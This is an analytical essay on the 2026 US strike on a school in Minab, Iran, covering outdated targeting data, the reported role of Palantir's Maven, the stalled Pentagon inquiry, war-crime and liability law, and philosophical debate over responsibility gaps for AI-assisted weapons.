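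The events that led to the strike began when a military building became a school. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that the building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017, new walls and entrances had apparently separated the school from the base. A satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. These details come from a Bloomberg investigation published in September, as retold by Erfan (2026) in a partisan newsletter article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*.

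An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to MIDB, the database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times, describes MIDB as a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

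The senators' letter cites reports that staff reviewed the site several more times after the analyst's note without anyone updating its entry in the database. In a separate letter, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote that the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target. A reviewer might reasonably have treated each past validation as separate evidence, although all of them could have rested on the same old entry.

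As war approached, officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, created the strike coordinates from the outdated data. The databases contained warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN) that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes. Two of CNN's sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) adds that there were repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence.

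The senators found this excuse weak because the administration had spent weeks planning the war. A rough calculation supports them. If 400 of the first 1,000 targets carried such a warning and each took an analyst two hours to recheck, twenty analysts working eight-hour days would have finished in five days. The real numbers are not public, and the work would have taken longer if the military had to collect new images or had few trained analysts available. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades. He also said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

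Two further checks could have caught the error. One is target vetting, an optional review of the intelligence behind a target, though it is unclear whether Central Command asked for it. The other is a last look by human reviewers in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, described in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Reviewers would normally have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, the check most likely to reveal the new walls, only if they already suspected that something at the site had changed.

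Nobody from the military's civilian-harm staff examined the site either. Erfan, again citing Bloomberg, reports that the Pentagon had cut these staff by about 90% and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one.

### What Maven did

Palantir's Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, the Pentagon's imagery programme. In the Iran war, it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the system also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and generated plans for the attack. With its help, US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

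Accounts differ on how much the software contributed to choosing those targets. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 of them on the first day. Albergotti says such models had a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents, and that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. The Minab base, however, was a known, fixed site on a list that the United States had compiled over decades.

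According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the Pentagon's internal review, said military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven then recommended it, among other sites, for attack on the first day. They also said some Central Command personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on proposed target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars took minutes.

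Some of those personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the school. If this account is right, staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the entry was sound, when Maven may not have been checking the entry's age. Minab would then involve an error of omission, a kind of automation bias that experiments on military personnel have barely tested. The databases did issue warnings about old entries, but commanders were bypassing them.

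Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Erfan treats this as a near-admission of fault. It is weak evidence, since a company can improve a product that worked as specified, but it shows that such a check was feasible within months. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so do not get them.

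### Did people or AI cause the strike?

In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people, not AI. Analysts had missed subtle changes in satellite images. They had also either overlooked public information about the school, which appeared even in Iranian business listings, or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than human-led systems.

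Bloomberg's September report named overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with outdated intelligence and staff cuts. Its sources deserve more weight on Maven's role because they took part in the internal review, whose first version did not exist until April. But they were anonymous, and the review remains secret. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon "blames AI" goes well beyond what Bloomberg's sources reportedly said.

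The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, because both trace the strike to an old database entry that people failed to correct. Albergotti's sources explained where the error came from, and Bloomberg's also explained why nobody caught it. The entry was wrong long before Maven recommended the site, and a staff working without Maven could have used the same list and struck the school. But with fewer targets to approve, they might have had time to look at a recent photograph.

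Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes a similar middle position, arguing that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make military and legal judgements. Lewis similarly says that, in his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up this kind of error.

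The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, and Bloomberg did not report otherwise. But this does little to establish who should answer for the strike. The person who approved it may have relied on an entry that others had validated, in a list that software had helped to assemble, after senior commanders had decided to disregard the warnings.

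### An inquiry that remains secret

President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible for the strike on the school. The New York Times (2026) reported that by 11 March a preliminary military finding had contradicted him. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported the start of a formal investigation, and the Pentagon put a general from outside Central Command in charge of it.

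In an administrative investigation of this type, the investigating officer collects statements and records, makes findings and can recommend discipline, but must refer any sign of a crime to criminal investigators. Just Security's *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School* draws on a study of more than 200 such investigations into civilian harm. Those investigations relied mainly on the military's own records and rarely included survivor interviews or site visits. An inquiry into Minab that worked this way would depend on the kind of records that had listed a school as a naval base.

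The general submitted a report in April, and Central Command kept it. A US official told CNN that the report was delayed because failures going back years needed further investigation. One of CNN's sources said the Pentagon was in "damage control". CNN's sources also said Central Command had restricted access to the interviews with those involved, even though commanders still launching strikes could have learned from them.

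By early July, the Pentagon had also not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. The official said the independent investigation was meant to replace it. CNN's sources disagreed and linked the decision to a similar review the agency had produced a year earlier, after strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. That review undermined Trump's claims about the strikes' success, and the agency's director later lost his job. If the sources are right, the clearest career penalty in the story followed an unwelcome assessment of an earlier operation, and it gave officials a reason to avoid another such assessment.

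The 25 senators asked for the full report by 20 July. Trump told an interviewer in July, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." Kaine asked to know by 14 August what procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and Representative Jason Crow asked for a publication date by 26 October. In mid-October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

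There also appears to be no public report that the Pentagon has disciplined anyone over Minab. It may have done so privately, or be waiting for the final version.

### Who paid for the errors

Punishment matched the findings of the inquiries more closely than the number of deaths. Sixteen people received penalties after 42 deaths at Kunduz, and nobody did after the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290. At Kunduz, investigators identified particular people who had skipped required steps. The inquiries into the Vincennes and the Patriots described stress, poor displays, broad software criteria and training that encouraged trust, and it is hard to single out one person when the causes are spread this widely. Four cases from one country are too few to establish a rule, and political pressure differed in each.

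If the pattern holds, who is held to account will depend largely on how the Minab report describes the failure. "Commanders bypassed warnings" resembles the Kunduz findings and identifies people who could be disciplined, while "personnel relied too much on Maven" resembles the findings on the Patriots, where the fault lay largely in training and design. Both descriptions may be accurate, but an institution that wanted to protect its senior officers would have a reason to emphasise the second. This is one reason outsiders want to see the evidence and not only a summary.

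Crootof blames the Pentagon, not AI, for preventable targeting mistakes. Her examples include an August 2021 strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after US forces misidentified their target. The United States called it a "tragic mistake", and the Pentagon later announced that nobody would be punished.

Minab differs from the earlier cases in its secrecy, although the delay alone is not unusual. The Pentagon published a version of the Vincennes report within seven weeks and the Kunduz report within seven months. Britain took about 14 months to publish its findings on the Tornado. Nine months after Minab, the public had learned about the analyst's note, the bypassed warnings and Maven's role mainly from leaks.

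### What an operator profile would have changed

On the Vincennes, a profile built from earlier drills might have shown that an operator misread altitude under pressure, and the console could have displayed "climbing" in large letters. The console could also have made things worse by removing figures from an overloaded operator's screen. Fogarty's team discovered the mistake by comparing the crew's statements with the ship's recordings. If each console had filtered its data to suit its user, recordings of the aircraft's movements would not have shown what each operator saw. Investigators would have needed a record of every screen and the profile shaping it.

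The Patriot crews would have had excellent profiles until they fired if they had been scored on speed and agreement with the machine. A better profile would have measured how often they accepted false classifications in exercises, which could have revealed the danger before the war. The defect was in the Army's training, since the crews were doing what it had taught them. If the Army had looked only at individual records, it might have retrained a few operators and left the course unchanged.

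A profile would probably have made the least difference at Kunduz. It might have shown that the crew tended to favor a visual match over the coordinates on their screens, and the system could then have given a louder warning when the two disagreed. It could not have supplied the missing list of protected sites or made headquarters check the coordinates. After the strike, though, a record of that tendency would have counted against the crew and against any commander who had seen it and sent them out without a briefing.

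At Minab, a profile of the analyst could have helped if the databases had been connected, because software could have given high priority to a doubt from someone whose past doubts had usually proved correct. Profiles of the people who approve targets could either help or hinder accountability. Suppose a commander dismisses 95 of every 100 warnings about old intelligence. A log of those dismissals would show investigators who ignored the warnings and how often, and could have prompted a superior to step in before the war. But a system designed to reduce unwanted alerts might learn from the same dismissals to stop showing that commander the warnings. In that case, the school would have stayed on the list, and the commander could have truthfully said that no warning appeared.

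## Who is legally responsible when an adaptive team makes an error?

A commander who never saw a warning may have a defence to one charge but not to another, because different offences require different states of mind. No court appears to have ruled on an error by an operator-adaptive system, so the legal treatment of such an error has to be inferred from general rules and cases about other weapons.

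In a hypothetical case, Operator B, the more accurate of the two operators in the vehicle example, has been on shift for 14 hours and is raising many more false alarms than the outdated profile shows. B and the machine both flag a family's car as a missile launcher. The console shows a 95% probability that the car is hostile, but the true figure with B this tired is 75%. The commander has authorised strikes at 90% or above, so B fires, and four civilians die.

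### The duty to check

Suppose B is American. The United States has ratified the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and the 1907 Hague Convention IV on land warfare. It has not ratified Additional Protocol I, which contains the most detailed rules on choosing targets, or the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court (ICC). Customary law, meaning rules that states follow because they regard them as legally binding, still applies to the United States and includes several of the protocol's targeting rules.

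One of these is the duty to take precautions. Article 57 of the protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to take constant care to spare civilians. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, notes that the United States accepts the general rule as customary law but interprets it more loosely than some of its allies do. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires people using force to distinguish targets in good faith, based on the information they have at the time. Australia, France and others interpret the duty as requiring accurate intelligence about the area before an attack.

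Which checks are feasible depends on the time and resources available. At Minab, the target was a fixed building, and unclassified satellite images showed that it had become a school. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes the use of years-old data there as difficult to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible. A vehicle that may drive off in two minutes leaves time for fewer checks, but a console could check the age of B's profile almost instantly.

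An attack's legality depends on the decision to attack, not the result. Corn (2024) explains in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability* that a wrong decision breaks the rules only if it was unreasonable given the information reasonably available. Even if B had been rested and the 95% figure had been correct, about one in 20 such strikes would have hit civilians, and those deaths alone would not have made the strikes unlawful. No treaty or court appears to have specified how high the probability must be. Since 2023, the Pentagon's manual has included a duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, but it gives no percentage.

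### When is a mistake a war crime?

A war crime is a serious violation of the laws of war that someone commits with a guilty state of mind, and lawyers disagree about which states of mind are enough. Other violations are not war crimes. Rona, in *The Iranian School Strike*, gives the example of a rule that prisoners of war may have musical instruments, which no war-crimes law appears to enforce.

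B would act with intent if B fired at a car B knew to be civilian. B would be reckless if B realised there was a substantial risk that the car was civilian and fired anyway without good reason. B would be negligent if the risk never occurred to B but would have occurred to a careful operator.

The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge for a conviction. Under Article 32, a mistake about the facts is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required state of mind. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, explain that an honest belief that the target was military therefore defeats the charge, even if the belief was unreasonable. The statute's drafters considered recklessness and left it out, and the ICC's appeals judges later rejected a lower chamber's attempt to interpret the statute as including it.

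The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a lower standard than the ICC's. In 2003, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, it held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts "wilfully", but that negligence is not enough. The ICRC has long taken the same view, and the Special Court for Sierra Leone accepted recklessness as sufficient for certain war crimes. Hathaway and Khan argue that the ICC has a stricter test because it is a court of last resort for the gravest crimes, and that its test does not limit customary law.

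These precedents have two weaknesses. The Yugoslavia tribunal itself held that recklessness was not enough for one kind of murder charge. Galić's case also involved nearly two years of shelling and sniping at civilians in Sarajevo, not one mistaken strike.

American practice is closer to the ICC's. According to Kumar, the US military generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately. The Uniform Code of Military Justice (UCMJ), the criminal law for US service members, does not list specific war crimes, so military prosecutors normally charge ordinary offences such as murder.

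### The dispute over Minab

The 2026 analyses of the Minab strike largely agree that the United States probably failed in its duty to take precautions, but they disagree about whether anyone committed a war crime.

Just Security concluded in March that an error in an old database falls well short of intent, because nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. In April, Kumar argued that recklessness could be enough. On this view, investigators should ask whether US forces disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk by failing to update their satellite images regularly. That month, more than 100 US-based international law experts said in a joint statement that the strike could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless.

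Marta Bo goes further in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), arguing that the lack of precautions was so obvious and the deaths so easy to foresee that the planners could hardly deny that they intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one. Gross failures to check can be evidence of recklessness, but merely careless people also fail to check, so a prosecutor would need some sign that a particular person had noticed the risk.

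CNN's later report that commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence may provide that sign. The report weakens Just Security's case against charging commanders, which assumed that nobody had specifically warned them. However, commanders who are warned that data is old may still not know that a building is a school, so the warnings support a charge of recklessness much better than one of intent.

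Rona proposes a charge based on failure to take precautions. The US War Crimes Act covers violations of Article 27 of the regulations attached to Hague Convention IV. That article requires attackers to take "all necessary steps" to spare, as far as possible, buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity. Rona concedes that schools are not listed but argues that they fall within these categories, and that failing to take adequate precautions is therefore a war crime under American law. No court appears to have adopted this argument. American courts also tend to require a guilty state of mind even when a criminal law does not mention one, so they might require recklessness.

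In September, a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Rona (2026) explains in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission attributed the Minab strike to a reckless failure to verify the target. Rona concludes that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

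Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also found that the school was the intended point of impact, which makes it harder to call the attack indiscriminate. As Rona had pointed out in March, lawyers normally use that term when the attacker is indifferent to what it hits, whereas these missiles hit the building that planners had chosen. "Reasonable grounds" is also a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

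Recklessness under customary law is the strongest basis for a war-crime charge over Minab, but the courts most likely to accept it may never hear the case. The ICC has no jurisdiction because neither the United States nor Iran is a member, although Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over crimes on Iranian territory. A future US administration could bring charges, since Rona finds no time limit under the War Crimes Act for war crimes that cause death. Some other countries could also try Americans who travelled there.

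### The operator

B honestly believed that the car was a launcher, which is a defence under the Rome Statute and probably under the American reading of "willfully". A court that accepted recklessness as sufficient for guilt would ask what B knew about the console. If instructors had taught B that it adjusts for tiredness, B had reason to trust the 95%. If they had taught B that profiles change only once a week, B, who was exhausted, had reason to doubt it. The prosecutor would still have to prove that B was aware of the risk, and exhaustion makes people less likely to notice their own mistakes.

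Dereliction of duty is easier to prove. Article 92 of the UCMJ punishes service members who wilfully or negligently fail to perform a duty they knew or should have known about. Just Security considers this the most realistic charge over Minab because it does not require intent to hit a civilian object. In B's case, the prosecutor would need to identify a specific duty, such as a standing order to hand over the console after 12 hours.

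The main obstacle to a dereliction charge is that the US Manual for Courts-Martial excludes ineptitude. It gives the example of a recruit who tries earnestly at rifle training and still fails to qualify. If B followed every order and simply misread the car, B could argue that this was also ineptitude.

More serious charges are possible. Corn writes that a grossly negligent decision to attack would meet the mental requirement for manslaughter under the UCMJ, but the prosecutor would also have to prove an unlawful killing. Brian Cox, a retired military lawyer whom Kumar quotes, says applying such offences to targeting is like "forcing a square peg through a round hole".

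### The commander

A prosecutor could charge the commander under command responsibility for failing to prevent or punish a crime by B, but legal tests differ on how much the commander must have known. Under the Rome Statute, it is enough that a military commander should have known of the crime, a standard that Hathaway and Khan call akin to negligence. Just Security describes the statute as requiring that the commander knew of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it, but that is the test for civilian superiors. The Yugoslavia tribunal's version of the customary rule was somewhat stricter than the "should have known" standard, requiring that information giving notice of the crimes was available to the commander, whether or not the commander had read it.

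The main obstacle is that the doctrine depends on a crime by a subordinate. If B made an honest mistake, there may have been no crime for the commander to prevent. The console cannot count as the subordinate who committed the crime, because criminal law treats it as equipment. In addition, a profile showing that B makes more errors when tired gives the commander notice of poor performance, not of crimes.

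A prosecutor would probably do better to focus on the commander's own decisions. Article 57 applies to people who plan attacks, and this commander set the 90% threshold and let B work with an outdated profile. Rona thinks people who set policies may be easier to prosecute than those who carry them out. Subordinates who follow orders are liable only if they knew the orders were unlawful or if the orders were manifestly unlawful.

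Hathaway and Khan cite the legal scholar Alex Whiting, who describes a typical reckless commander as one who had time to reflect but was indifferent to whether targets were military or civilian. B's commander had weeks to set an expiry time for profiles. But if nobody had explained that profiles go out of date, failing to set one looks more like ignorance than indifference. Dereliction would again fit better, provided the army had made the commander responsible for checking profiles.

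### The state

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so victims don't have to identify a guilty individual. Hague Convention IV makes a state that violates its regulations liable to pay compensation "if the case demands". State responsibility doesn't generally require intent, so several people's small failures could together amount to one violation. In B's case, the duty roster showed a 14-hour shift, engineers knew that profiles are slow to reflect fatigue, and the console held the date of the last update. The army could have failed to make a feasible check even if none of these people was reckless. No court appears to have decided how to combine such knowledge when part of it is in an operator profile.

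Crootof points out that the law leaves a loophole for accidents, because a state that has committed no wrongful act bears no legal responsibility. The United States could argue that relying on a 95% probability was reasonable, but this argument would weaken if the same mistake kept happening.

Hathaway and Khan drew on US military assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties. They concluded that some errors were the predictable result of a system that learned too little from its mistakes, and that requiring states to correct such systems would do more good than prosecuting more individuals. If an army's logs showed ten wrongful strikes by tired operators with outdated profiles, the army would struggle to argue that an eleventh was unforeseeable.

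Finding a court is the main obstacle. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over the airliner that the Vincennes shot down, relying partly on a 1955 treaty between the two countries. The case ended in 1996 with the settlement that compensated the victims' families. The United States has since withdrawn from that treaty. The UN mission's report on Minab is not legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected it.

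### The developer

Crootof writes that military contractors are indemnified from product liability, which leaves taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians to bear the losses from defects. This protection is strong but not absolute. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine who drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards. The US Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about.

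Foreign civilians face another barrier, which is wartime immunity. Relatives of people killed by the Vincennes sued both the United States and companies that had helped to build the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims because the US government is immune from claims over combat activities in wartime, and the court extended that immunity to the contractors. In November 2025, the Supreme Court heard *Hencely v. Fluor*, a case about the limits of contractors' protection, so older rulings may not settle a new claim.

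Liability for a defective product often does not depend on the maker's state of mind. Criminal charges against a developer's staff would be much harder to prove, because prosecutors would usually have to show that the staff knew they were assisting a crime. Dereliction charges under Article 92 apply only to uniformed service members.

Adaptation could weaken the developer's defence under *Boyle*. The family's lawyers could argue that the government had approved the console it tested, not the version running with B's profile. The developer would reply that the government had approved the method of updating profiles, which produced that version. No court appears to have decided between these arguments. The duty to warn is simpler. If the developer had hidden test results showing that profiles take hours to reflect an operator's fatigue, it would lose the *Boyle* defence, though it might keep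 the protection for combat activities.

A developer can also blame the army's settings. Bo writes in the Asser Institute's article that military planners select the data that AI targeting platforms use, and that failing to ensure the data is recent would violate the duty of precautions. Bo adds that these platforms can flag old data. But Palantir reportedly did not add a feature for rechecking intelligence until after Minab, so it is unclear how much planners could have done with Maven's settings at the time.

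### If the facts were different

Suppose the console had detected B's tiredness and, without telling B, reduced B's workload by hiding a ground unit's message that children were getting into the car. This would strengthen B's defence. A court would probably judge B by what was on the screen and the army by all the information it held, including the message. Investigators would ask who had approved a setting that could hide such a message, and whether B knew that the console was filtering messages.

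Now suppose the console had a feature to adjust for tiredness, but it did not work. International law does not specifically require machines that compensate for tired operators, so lacking the feature would not by itself be a violation. But once the army has the feature, it can hardly argue that using it was not feasible. If someone switched it off without good reason, that person might be derelict in their duty. If a software fault disabled it, the family might have a claim against the developer, subject to the contractor defences. B would be at fault only if B knew, or should have known, that the feature was not working.

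B would be in the weakest position after overriding a correct warning. Suppose the console displayed a warning that B's error rate had risen and a recommendation to get a second opinion, but B dismissed the message and fired. The warning would be evidence that B knew about the risk, which a charge of recklessness requires. It would also support a charge of dereliction or manslaughter, but it would not prove intent to kill civilians.

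B's lawyer would ask how often such warnings had been wrong. If 38 of the previous 40 had proved needless, ignoring the next one would look less reckless. The lawyer would also ask how long the warning was on the screen, and whether waiting would have put other soldiers in danger.

In a final version, B's profile included a chart of B's errors by hour, although the console did not yet use it to calculate probabilities. The commander saw from the chart the evening before that B's errors rose sharply late in a shift, but still assigned B to work for 14 hours. This would be strong evidence of dereliction and perhaps of the commander's own recklessness. But command responsibility would still depend on whether B had committed a crime, so under that doctrine an honest mistake by B could protect a commander who knew about the danger.

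### What a profile can prove

Direct evidence of what an attacker was thinking is rare, so prosecutors usually rely on circumstantial evidence. Corn suggests looking at what the attacker knew about the enemy, what precautions they took, how they had behaved before, and how they had responded when subordinates broke the rules. A profile could also show that a commander had notice of a weakness and what the commander did about it.

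A profile could also excuse an operator. Operator B's profile would show that the console was using an outdated error rate and that B had usually been reliable. Operator A could use a long record of honest errors to support a defence of ineptitude. In both cases, the profile would direct attention to the people who trained the operator, assigned the shift or chose the settings.

But data collected to help B could also be used to punish B. Heart readings and practice scores might show that B had known for months that being tired led to mistakes. American military courts generally do not allow evidence of past acts just to suggest that someone acted the same way again, but they may allow it to prove knowledge. A prosecutor could therefore show that B had read a report on those mistakes, but could not simply argue that an operator with B's record must have been careless this time.

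US military investigators must also warn suspects of their rights before questioning them. Sensors that record a soldier's stress all day do so without such a warning, and no court appears to have decided whether the lack of a warning limits how the data can be used.

Operators who expect prosecutors to use their profiles have a reason to hide their weaknesses. The US armed forces have a similar problem after aircraft accidents, so they hold safety investigations separately from legal ones and can promise witnesses that their statements will not be used to discipline them. An army could protect profiles in the same way, but a complete ban on using them as evidence would prevent B from citing the profile as a defence and could hide a commander's neglect. The army could instead keep profiles out of promotion decisions and minor disciplinary cases but allow them in investigations of deaths.

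### What the logs would need to show

No court has specified what an operator-adaptive system must record. The legal tests suggest that investigators would need at least the following.

| Record | Question it would help to answer |
|---|---|
| The software version, the profile in use and the date of its last update | Was the army using a version it had approved, with current data? |
| Everything on B's screen, and every message that the console hid or delayed | What could B have known? |
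| The probability shown, the figures behind it and the weight given to B's report | Did the outdated profile lead to the recommendation? |
| B's judgement before and after seeing the machine's, and any warnings B dismissed | Did B think independently and notice the risk? |
| Who chose the settings, and which alerts the commander received and opened | Did the commander have notice? |
| The developer's test results and its warnings to the army | Does the developer have a defence under *Boyle*? |

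With these records, investigators could rerun the calculation using B's recent false-alarm rate. But if that rate came from only ten images, it would be too imprecise to show whether the result should have been above or below the 90% threshold, so a court could not be sure beyond reasonable doubt that an updated profile would have prevented the strike.

Bo suggests that blockchain-based audit trails could help investigators. They make records difficult to alter, but they don't ensure that the console recorded the right information.

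Armies would also have to keep the records. Just Security notes that states must investigate credible allegations of serious violations. An army that deleted profiles after each deployment to protect its soldiers' privacy could destroy evidence needed for such an investigation.

Prosecutors outside the army might never see the logs. Corn asks whether a court should ever hold it against a defendant when someone resists giving prosecutors evidence about the decision to attack. Doing so could be unfair to B, because the army controls the logs and might be withholding the ones that would clear B.

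## Can blame be fairly assigned to anyone?

Suppose an exhausted operator fires because of a probability calculated from an outdated profile, and four civilians die. Even if the army hands over every log and a court finds that nobody broke the law, the victims' relatives can still ask who deserves the blame. Some philosophers argue that when a learning machine contributes to a death, there may be nobody who deserves it.

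### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias wrote in 2004 of a "responsibility gap" in harms caused by machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, reviews the debate that followed about lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The argument has four steps:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and had some control over it.
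2. A learning machine changes its behaviour in response to what it encounters, so its developers cannot predict what it will do, and the commander who sends it out does not control what it attacks.
3. The machine cannot deserve blame either, because it has no consciousness and punishment would mean nothing to it.
4. So if such a machine causes a harm that nobody intended and no carelessness explains, nobody deserves blame for it.

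The argument concerns harms that occur even when everyone involved meant well and took care. It does not cover cases where someone is plainly to blame, such as an engineer who programs a weapon to hunt civilians. Sparrow thought we owe even our enemies someone who accepts responsibility for their deaths. Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, disputes the argument but explains that, if it succeeds, using autonomous weapons is wrong in principle, even if no state ever abuses them.

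Matthias and Sparrow's argument can extend to a weapon that a person fires, if the machine shapes what that person believes. They were not writing about machines that profile their operators, and B's console only gave advice, while B pressed the button. But B had no control over the 95% figure and did not know that the profile behind it was out of date.

### Did people really lack knowledge and control?

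The claim that the commander lacks control is the easiest to attack. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) considers Sparrow's example of a commander who activates an autonomous weapon that later kills the wrong person. It argues that the commander could have left the weapon switched off, and so had control and can deserve blame. Wood (2024) similarly argues that almost every use of an "autonomous" weapon involves someone who is obviously responsible for deciding to deploy it and for what follows.

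A person can control whether a machine starts without controlling what it does next, especially if its profile of the operator keeps changing. Wood (2025) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that people can keep control and responsibility if they use such systems to extend their own will. A console extends the operator's will when it enlarges the image of a vehicle the operator has chosen to inspect, but not when it secretly gives the operator's report less weight, because the operator never chose to have it discounted.

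The claim that nobody could foresee the harm may also rest on too strict a standard of foresight. On the ordinary view that Oimann describes, a person must be able to foresee the kind of outcome a device is likely to produce. It would be enough for B's commander to know that operators tire, that profiles are slow to reflect this, and that the console then recommends more strikes on civilians, without predicting that a family would drive down that road. A commander who knows this and uses the console anyway has accepted a risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it.

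I find no stronger reply where operator-adaptive systems are concerned, because so many of their likely failures are of familiar kinds.

 The reply fails if all the commander knew was that something might go wrong, which is true of every weapon and every subordinate.

### Accepting blame, sharing it or doing without it

Another reply is that someone can take on responsibility through their role. Oimann discusses a proposal by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens under which people agree in advance to answer for whatever military robots do. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether a person could take responsibility simply by declaring it. If B's general made such a declaration, the relatives would have someone to question, and the general would have a reason to be careful. But a general who had been careful would still not be negligent. Nor does a volunteer fill what John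 Danaher, cited by Oimann, calls a "retribution gap", in which people want to see a wrongdoer punished and no suitable candidate exists.

A person's role can justify blaming them if it gives them real power. Commanders decide where, when and against whom to use a weapon, but Oimann worries that they may be blamed for their rank alone. Commanders normally train their human subordinates, whereas other people determine most of what a learning machine does. If a console adapts to its operator, those people include the operator, whose habits help shape it.

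Blame can also fall on several people. Sven Nyholm, whom Oimann discusses, compares a military robot to a child who may do most of the gardening, but at a parent's request and under the parent's supervision. Oimann adds that responsibility is not a fixed amount that people divide among themselves. If B's commander knowingly assigned an exhausted operator and the developer hid bad test results, neither is less to blame because of the other.

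Sharing blame works less well if ten people each made a small, forgivable oversight. It may then be right to blame the army as a whole but harsh to blame any one of the ten. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Oimann distinguishes it from a responsibility gap because a group can still be blamed.

A few philosophers would blame the machine. Daniel Tigard suggests sanctions such as restricting what it may do or rewriting its code. Oimann rejects treating today's weapons as moral agents. The console example supports this view, because deleting B's profile might prevent another death but would not punish the console, just as replacing a worn brake does not punish the brake.

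Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is more optimistic, arguing that responsibility gaps need not be a problem even if they exist. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute is partly about words, since people can deeply regret a death and still accept that it was an accident.

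In Oimann's account, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare weapons to bridges to explain when a failure counts as an accident. Someone is at fault if a bridge collapses under conditions it was built to withstand, but perhaps nobody is if it collapses in a storm so rare that guarding against it would have been unreasonably expensive. By this standard, B's strike was probably not an accident, because a tired operator at the end of a long shift is an ordinary condition of war.

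### Soldiers as handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes a way to give someone the knowledge and control that fair blame requires. Soldiers would see themselves as handlers of opaque AI rather than its users, and would work with it as other soldiers work with combat assault dogs. A dog handler cannot see into the dog's mind, and the dog may disobey. But the handler has watched it train and can often sense when it is about to misbehave. Deciding when to take off the muzzle is a central part of the job, so the handler answers for the dog's mistakes.

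AI handlers would likewise take part in training their machine. They would learn what data it was trained on, watch it make mistakes and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would judge whether using it was lawful and halt strikes that were too dangerous. Afterwards, they would help technicians find faults and decide how to retrain it. Wood argues that familiarity with the machine matters more than a technical explanation of each output, especially when there is no time to read one.

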